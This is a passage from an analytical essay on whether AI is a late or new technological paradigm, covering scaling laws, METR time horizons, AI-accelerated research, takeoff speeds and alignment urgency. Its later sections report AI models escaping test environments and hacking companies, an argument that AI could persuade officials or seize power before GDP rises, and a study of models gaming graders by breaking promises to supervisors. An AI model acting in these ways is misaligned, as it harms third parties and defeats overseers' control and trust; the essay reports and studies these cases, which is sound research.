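A crash would not show that AI was useless or which phase of a surge it belongs to. Railways were useful, and they had one crash early in their surge and another near its end. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, about two decades after the *Rocket*, and Perez counts the collapse as the turning point before a golden age. American railway companies later borrowed too much and helped cause the panic of 1873, as EconoFact describes. That panic came 44 years after the *Rocket* and two years before the next revolution in Perez's scheme began.

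The years after a crash would be more informative:

- If Perez is right, governments should reform finance, and firms outside the technology industry should then lead a long expansion.
- If Colin is right that computing is mature, investors should earn ordinary returns from AI and move their money elsewhere, perhaps into electricity grids.
- If AI began a new revolution in 2020, a crash before 2030 would be surprisingly early, though less so with a start in 2012.

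The break-in-pattern reading implies nothing about share prices. A crash would be relevant mainly if companies stopped buying chips, since the number of machine researchers depends on the supply of computing power. Less money would also shrink AI developers' budgets, including for safety research. But if investors sold shares because credit had become expensive and customers kept buying, data centres would be sold at lower prices and keep running, as the fibre-optic networks did. Idle chips would be much stronger evidence against AI than a fall in Nvidia's shares.

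## Are the returns to computing power diminishing?

Technology companies buy chips because they expect more computing power to produce more capable AI. In Perez's scheme, a mature paradigm yields smaller improvements at rising cost, as mass production did by the time manufacturers were launching electric can-openers. Steeply falling returns would therefore support the late-phase reading, especially Colin's version.

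### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and developers measure its error by how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Part of that error is irreducible, because nobody can always guess how a sentence will continue. The rest shrinks in a regular way as developers use more training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in training:

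reducible error = *a* × *C*^(−*k*)

Here *C* is training compute, *a* is a constant, and *k* measures how fast the error falls. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues described this kind of pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and measured a *k* of about 0.05. To halve the error, developers must multiply compute by 2^20, or about a million, because (2^20)^(−0.05) = 1/2.

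| Increase in training compute | Reducible error left if *k* = 0.05 | Reducible error left if *k* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 71% |
| 100 times | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 63% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 13% |

The last column is probably closer to the truth. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve to the whole error, including the irreducible part. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and subtracted the irreducible part. Their formula implies a *k* of about 0.15, so halving the reducible error takes about a hundred times the compute, which is still a poor return.

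*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, centres on the million-fold figure. Ord argues that people admire scaling laws because the trend holds so reliably, but overlook that the returns it describes are consistently poor.

Ord is right about error, but customers pay for finished work, and a model's ability can improve a lot while its average error falls only slightly. Suppose a model's error averages 2 bits a word, where each extra bit means the model gave the right word half the probability, and one word in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem. A model that can only guess might give that answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, an error of about 10 bits. If it learns to solve the problems, its average error falls by only about 0.01 bits, or half a per cent.

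Long tasks magnify small improvements too. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. Halving its error rate raises that to 61 per cent, and at one mistake per thousand steps it reaches 90 per cent.

### Money, text and electricity

Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Perez expects rising costs in a mature technology, though investors also spend more during a frenzy.

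Developers may also run short of data, electricity and chips. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, also published by Epoch AI in 2024, found that electricity was the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips, but concluded that a developer could probably train a model with about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. Based on the table above, such a run would remove between a third and three-quarters of the reducible error.

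Chip supply has not yet stopped the growth of AI computing capacity. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists an Epoch AI finding that global capacity doubles every seven months.

Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between compute and ability has become unpredictable, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model released only the year before. Developers can also delete many of a trained model's parameters with little loss, which suggests that they wasted much of the compute used in training.

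This is a good argument against spending ever more on larger models. It is weaker support for the view that AI is the late phase of the information revolution, because Hooker's small models improved through better data and training methods, and a paradigm that can still be improved this cheaply is hardly exhausted.

Computing is a well-documented case of diminishing returns to research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling roughly every two years only because the industry hired more researchers.

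But the number of researchers started rising when the ICT revolution did, and kept rising through the decades when computers changed the economy most. Growing research effort therefore doesn't show that a paradigm is near its end. The gains were also large relative to the added effort. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times.

### Faster gains since 2024

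Developers have meanwhile been getting more from each operation. Baily and colleagues report that training costs halve every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Epoch AI estimated that the compute behind the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. Multiplying the two gives a yearly increase of roughly 11- to 14-fold in "effective compute", the amount developers would have needed to get the same results with the old algorithms.

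From late 2024, AI developers also relied much more on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method produced the reasoning models and doesn't require new human-written text.

Epoch AI compared reasoning models with earlier ones on four measures of ability. On three of them, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier ones. On the fourth, an index made from unusual machine-learning tasks, progress did not accelerate. Several other curves fitted the data almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

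In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated that developers had to increase reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to get the benefit of letting a model think 100 times longer. Increases on that scale were feasible while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, but not once it rivalled the rest. On this view, the gains of 2025 came from a period when reinforcement learning could be scaled up cheaply, and that period was about to end.

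Progress in the following year did not slow as that argument would suggest. The writer Benjamin Todd, more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, an Epoch AI benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September, as Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

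A test score cannot go above 100 per cent, so METR uses a scale without a ceiling. It times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks and then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's "time horizon". The newsletter Understanding AI gives these figures:

| Model | Released | Time a person needs for tasks the model completes |
|---|---|---|
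| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, a roughly 17-fold increase each year.

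If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, each doubling of compute went with about 0.8 doublings of task length on the older trend and about 1.9 on the newer one, so by this measure the returns rose. This overstates the returns to compute alone, since better algorithms and reinforcement learning contributed to the same gains, but those improvements are also part of the paradigm.

### How far to trust the time horizons

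Estimates of the longest time horizons are uncertain. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses.

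*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, though a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the time-horizon scale because tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 in the table fell in that easier range, while the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was above it, so Fithian's correction makes the recent gains look larger relative to the earlier ones.

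A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. METR chooses self-contained problems with answers that a computer can score, and it released an updated test in November 2026 because ordinary work is rarely like that. In the title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe relevant abilities as rapidly improving and harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

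*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares how long a task AI can complete according to benchmark scores with the lengths OpenAI and Google recorded on their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's widened between June and October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

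Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two leaders of its capabilities index, real work from its office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Returns to computing power have held up best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which is also where reinforcement learning works best. Progress has been slower on messier work, which AI would have to do to replace a company's managers. This uneven progress is not maturity in Perez's sense, because a mature technology improves slowly everywhere.

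### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI does more of the research, falling returns to human effort matter less. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR staff in for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

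Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take that guess largely on trust.

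Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, convert METR's findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This is consistent with simple arithmetic, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent under even the most aggressive version of their model.

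In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited its latest model's above-trend score to more compute and investment, which counts against steeply falling returns.

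By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it had figures to support it and the interview did not. Anthropic may be ahead, or its index may make it look that way.

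OpenAI's position lies between the two. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could work as a "research intern", carrying out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many bottlenecks.

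In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring, Todd thought AI was making researchers noticeably more productive but probably not causing a large acceleration. Newer models have since helped more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two AI models rather than people with and without AI.

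### What faster research costs in labour

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a twofold acceleration requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity.

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If each normally supplies half the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
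2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the gain in labour productivity that sustains the same pace may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of such gains. Programmers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Kwa, also of METR, argues that faster coding alone brings limited gains in research, though some colleagues disagree.

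Cotra's calculation includes severe diminishing returns, with ten times the labour only doubling speed. It still results in acceleration because AI can multiply research labour far faster than hiring could. How long that lasts depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the figure is above 1, the threshold in Trammell and Korinek's growth model, AI researchers could in principle keep accelerating software progress without any more chips.

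Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI studied several kinds of software and estimated about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson settled on 1.2 for AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. Calculating from Bloom and colleagues' figures gives about 5 for chips, but chip designs need factories and cannot improve as fast as software.

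Most such estimates come from years in which researchers' computing power was also growing rapidly. If experiments account for half the progress, an estimate of 1.4 falls to 0.7 and the acceleration fades. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading laboratories to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. Labour could replace compute easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that took account of the growing size of frontier experiments.

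METR's visit might have narrowed this range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues have looked into why their own model predicted so much less, but have reached no strong conclusion.

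## What each reading implies for takeoff speed

Faster research inside Anthropic or OpenAI changes the wider economy only when other firms use the results, so AI's abilities and the economy can grow at very different rates. Chips, for example, became about two million times denser after the early 1970s, while American output per person kept growing at its usual rate.

Tom Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed" in *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). If regulation and safety concerns kept very capable AI out of most workplaces and eased only over decades, capabilities would take off quickly and economic impact slowly. Impact could also take off faster than capabilities if each generation of AI reached its users sooner than the one before.

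### Definitions of slow and fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. In a summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson argues that people disagree more about the period before that, when AI is below human level but already hugely useful. He measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

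Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if a firm could profitably make the necessary changes within a year by giving them priority, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The measure therefore leaves out most of the delay in adoption.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected the step from 20 to 100 per cent automation to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guesses that training AI capable of full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI capable of 20 per cent automation. If effective compute kept growing 11- to 14-fold a year, as it has recently, developers would close that gap in three and a half to four years, even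 if AI did not speed up research.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. World output now doubles about every 19 years, and 1974 was the last time its growth averaged more than 5 per cent over five years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than any world growth on record.

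Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version. He therefore expects someone to build AI that is nearly as good as the most powerful kind before anyone builds the most powerful kind, and that earlier AI would already speed up growth. But he also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

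Davidson restates the definition as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. His best guess was that one or two ratios would reach 3 or 4, and he put the chance that one would exceed 8 at more than 20 per cent.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still produce a sudden jump in output, because its share of the economy starts so small. For example, AI's output might start at 1 per cent of the total and quadruple every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 per cent.

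| Year | AI's part | Everything else | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 1 | 4 | 101 | 105 | 5% |
| 2 | 16 | 103 | 119 | 13% |
| 3 | 64 | 105 | 169 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 107 | 363 | 115% |

Output more than doubles in the fourth year but did not double over the previous four, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI grew at a constant rate. If AI's part only tripled each year, output would just have time to double over four years before it doubled in one, and the takeoff would be slow.

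### The three readings compared

Davidson also calculated how long world output took to double in the past. It was doubling about every 223 years up to 1820, every 83 years up to 1870 and every 33 years up to 1913. The ratio of each doubling time to the next was between 2.4 and 2.7 in that period. Since 1913, doubling times have ranged from 15 to 31 years, and no ratio has exceeded 1.7.

The mass production and ICT surges both fall largely within that later period. If AI's effect is similar, the next doubling should take at least eleven years, which means growth of at most about 6 per cent a year. Even the largest ratio of the industrial age, 2.7, would give a doubling time of seven years. On both the late-phase and new-paradigm readings, there would be no takeoff in Christiano's sense, slow or fast.

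| Reading | AI's abilities | The economy |
|---|---|---|
| Late-phase, Colin's version | Improve more slowly and at rising cost as computing matures | Modest gains that come quickly and then fade |
| Late-phase, Perez's version | Can keep improving fast, as chips did | A golden age if governments reform finance |
| New-paradigm | Improve fast for decades as the key input gets cheaper | Most gains come after a crash, perhaps in the 2040s or later |
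| Break-in-pattern | Speed up once AI does most AI research | Little change at first, then growth beyond the historical range |

Perez's golden age would be a large change by recent standards. The 15-year doubling that ended in 1977, which covers much of the post-war golden age, corresponds to growth of just under 5 per cent a year. Her scheme does not predict how fast AI's abilities will grow. Colin's version comes closest to predicting this, but the rapid gains of the past two years fit it poorly.

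The break-in-pattern reading is compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff. If Galor is right that growth stays steady until AI passes a threshold, output could jump without first doubling over four years. If machines instead remove the weak links in production and research one at a time, growth would rise in steps and the takeoff could be slow.

Physical limits would hold the economy back even if AI abilities rose without limit, because a house, for example, would still need bricks and someone or something to lay them. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until people or machines build more physical capital or improve technology.

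### How adoption affects growth

Suppose AI raises output by 30 per cent once every firm has fully adopted it. Going from 10 to 90 per cent adoption would deliver four-fifths of that gain, or 24 per cent of the original output. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, so growth would be faster than average in the middle years.

| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Average addition to growth, points a year | Addition in the fastest year |
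|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 15 years | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Adoption over thirty years would be close to the pace at which electric motors spread through American factories. An extra 0.8 points a year would be about half the American productivity revival of the late 1990s. Adoption over five years would lift American growth to around 7 per cent, exceptionally fast for a rich country.

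In both cases the extra growth would end when adoption did, leaving output 30 per cent higher and growth back at its old rate. Even the five-year case falls well short of a four-year doubling. Output would double that quickly only if the 30 per cent gain became much larger during adoption, either because AI became far more capable or because it sped up research in general. Adoption time therefore explains much of the difference between a weak and a strong boom, but growth of 20 or 100 per cent a year would also require much more capable AI.

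### Who expects what

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast society changes will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They think this delay could be shortened, and ask, for instance, what stops drug companies from doing more of the testing in computer simulations.

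The "normal technology" position developed from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay includes electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies. The position is compatible with both the late-phase and the new-paradigm readings, since either allows AI's abilities to rise much faster than economic output. Kapoor and his co-authors expect abilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

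Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects more change than that but doubts it will be sudden. In the podcast interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil sees around a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

He thinks the evidence is too thin to be highly confident in a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find ever better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and perhaps make ten years of progress in six months. He still expects AI's abilities to keep improving, and thinks that in 2027 it will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Full automation by 2040, 14 years from now, would also be quick by the standards of economic history, since half of one of Perez's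 surges usually takes 20 to 30 years.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before that forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

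The new forecast combines several methods:

- A straight-line projection of AI's growing judgement about which research to pursue gives July or September 2027.
- A projection of how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out gives late 2027.
- A projection of the productivity gains that laboratory staff report gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model gives a median of February 2027, after the forecasters discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress.

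These dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, since most use information from Anthropic. The forecasters name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had moved only slightly earlier. A forecast that moves this far because of an assessment of one company could move back if the next assessment is less striking.

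Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Erdil's interview, changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's reasoning starts from mathematics, where AI went in about three years from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems. A common objection is that mathematicians want new concepts and fields as well as proofs. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. A laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and it can measure that directly, for example by how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

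Critics answered that someone still has to choose the measure, and that a system trained to raise a score may learn to game it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that advances in AI are usually general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it then worked well for many other tasks. He admits that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything. He expects automated AI research to fix that by making as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

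Patel's case is strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble a search with a clear score. Models did badly at Epoch AI's office work and when METR tried to have them design evaluations, both of which were less clearly defined tasks. Patel and the sceptics differ mainly on whether those weaknesses would stop AI from doing most AI research.

### How past forecasts turned out

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

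| Question | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 per cent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
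| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |

Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, around 2054. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis less than two years later.

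Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

This is a short record, and many of the questions concern benchmarks and other tasks that a computer can score, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasters who underestimated progress on such tests could still overestimate it in office work or robotics. But over these 18 months, abilities rose quickly while the economy changed slowly, as Kapoor and his co-authors would expect.

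### From firms to AI laboratories

If AI resembles electricity, the history of electric motors suggests that takeoff will be slow in the wider economy. Factory owners had steam plant to scrap and buildings to rearrange, and an insurer or a hospital may likewise take decades to reorganise around AI. That history is much weaker evidence that takeoff will be slow inside a company whose business is making AI.

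An AI laboratory has few of those obstacles. Its work is already on computers, its staff know the technology better than anyone, and it can use a model months before customers do. Patel's figures show how fast adoption can be. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to more than 26 per cent in August. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 of AI coding work a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

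These figures measure use, and the pace of progress may rise much less, as Google DeepMind's experience suggests. Industries that could use their own products in research are a better historical guide to progress inside laboratories. Chipmakers have long designed new chips on computers built from earlier ones, yet chip density kept rising at a steady pace. A supporter of the late-phase reading could reasonably cite this as a precedent for rapid but steady improvement in AI. The reply is that computers only assisted chip designers, whereas AI may replace most of the researchers.

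Slow adoption could also hold back AI abilities indirectly, because customers must eventually pay for the developers' computing power. If ordinary firms adopted AI as slowly as they adopted electric motors, revenue would eventually fall short of developers' plans, and computing power would grow more slowly. Investors can cover the shortfall for some years, so slow adoption is a better reason to doubt rapid progress in the 2030s than in 2027. It would do even less to slow a software-only singularity, which by definition would not need more chips.

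### GDP as a warning signal

If abilities can run far ahead of output, GDP figures may give little warning of dangerous AI. Kokotajlo made this argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), long before the AI Futures Project's forecasts. He defines a "point of no return" as the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and argues that it could easily come before growth speeds up.

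Economic growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace clerks, but it might be worth the money as a political faction's secret adviser. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, whereas a political or military takeover can be quicker. Kokotajlo thinks an AI might not even need to take over, only to persuade officials that existing safeguards are adequate and that people asking for more are paranoid. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from the global temperature.

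Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, although world output was still roughly on its old trend and did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Readers who replied to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that growth was already rising by 1700, and that the leading countries' output would be a better measure than the world's. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported part of his argument less than he had thought.

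The best reply is Christiano's, which Kokotajlo reported in a later review of his own essay. Christiano argued that AI products take far less time to develop and release than most earlier products did. Companies could therefore deploy a powerful system widely, and raise growth, in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This is plausible for software, and AI developers' revenue has grown extremely quickly. It is less convincing for hospitals, factories and construction sites, which produce much of the economy's output. Kokotajlo said the reply had not significantly changed his view.

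The events of 2026 fit Kokotajlo's argument better than Christiano's, because AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while economists were still debating whether it had raised productivity. But Christiano's claim is about much more powerful systems, which would be more useful to ordinary firms, so it remains largely untested.

If world GDP growth rose above 5 per cent without a recovery from a war or slump, AI would be the most likely cause. But growth that stays at 3 per cent is compatible with all three readings, and with AI being close to a point of no return. The forum's readers suggested share prices and forecasting sites as earlier indicators, but neither has done well. Superforecasters were among the slowest to predict AI's recent progress, and Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value in the weeks before Alpöge released his proof.

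## What each reading implies for the urgency of alignment work

One could argue that if AI belongs to the late phase of the information revolution, it will change the economy slowly and researchers will have decades to solve alignment. Supporters of the new-paradigm reading could make a similar argument, since a sixth surge would also take decades.

Narayanan gives a mild version in slides for a World Bank conference, which draw on his work with Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and says of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

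### From slow change to time to spare

Even if the late-phase reading is right and the economy changes slowly, alignment work is not necessarily less urgent. The three readings classify economic effects, while alignment problems depend on what AI systems can do and how developers train them. A developer can run a dangerous model in its own laboratory before any customer has adopted it.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar distinction about misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they explain that only their forecast for jobs rests on slow adoption. Their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, because an attacker can use it without first reorganising a company.

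Misaligned behaviour has already caused harm without wide adoption. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that both companies disclosed such incidents in July 2026. OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company to find the answers. Anthropic said that its models had hacked three companies after an outside firm mistakenly gave them internet access.

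People with very different forecasts agree that alignment is unsolved. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that forecast look too cautious, but the agreement about alignment did not depend on it.

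Slow adoption helps in one respect. A misaligned model can do less damage if hospitals, banks and power grids do not yet rely on it, and its users may find some faults while the stakes are low, though only faults that show up in ordinary use.

### Models that learn to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the automatic grader will score highly. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards the right things.

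*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

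| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
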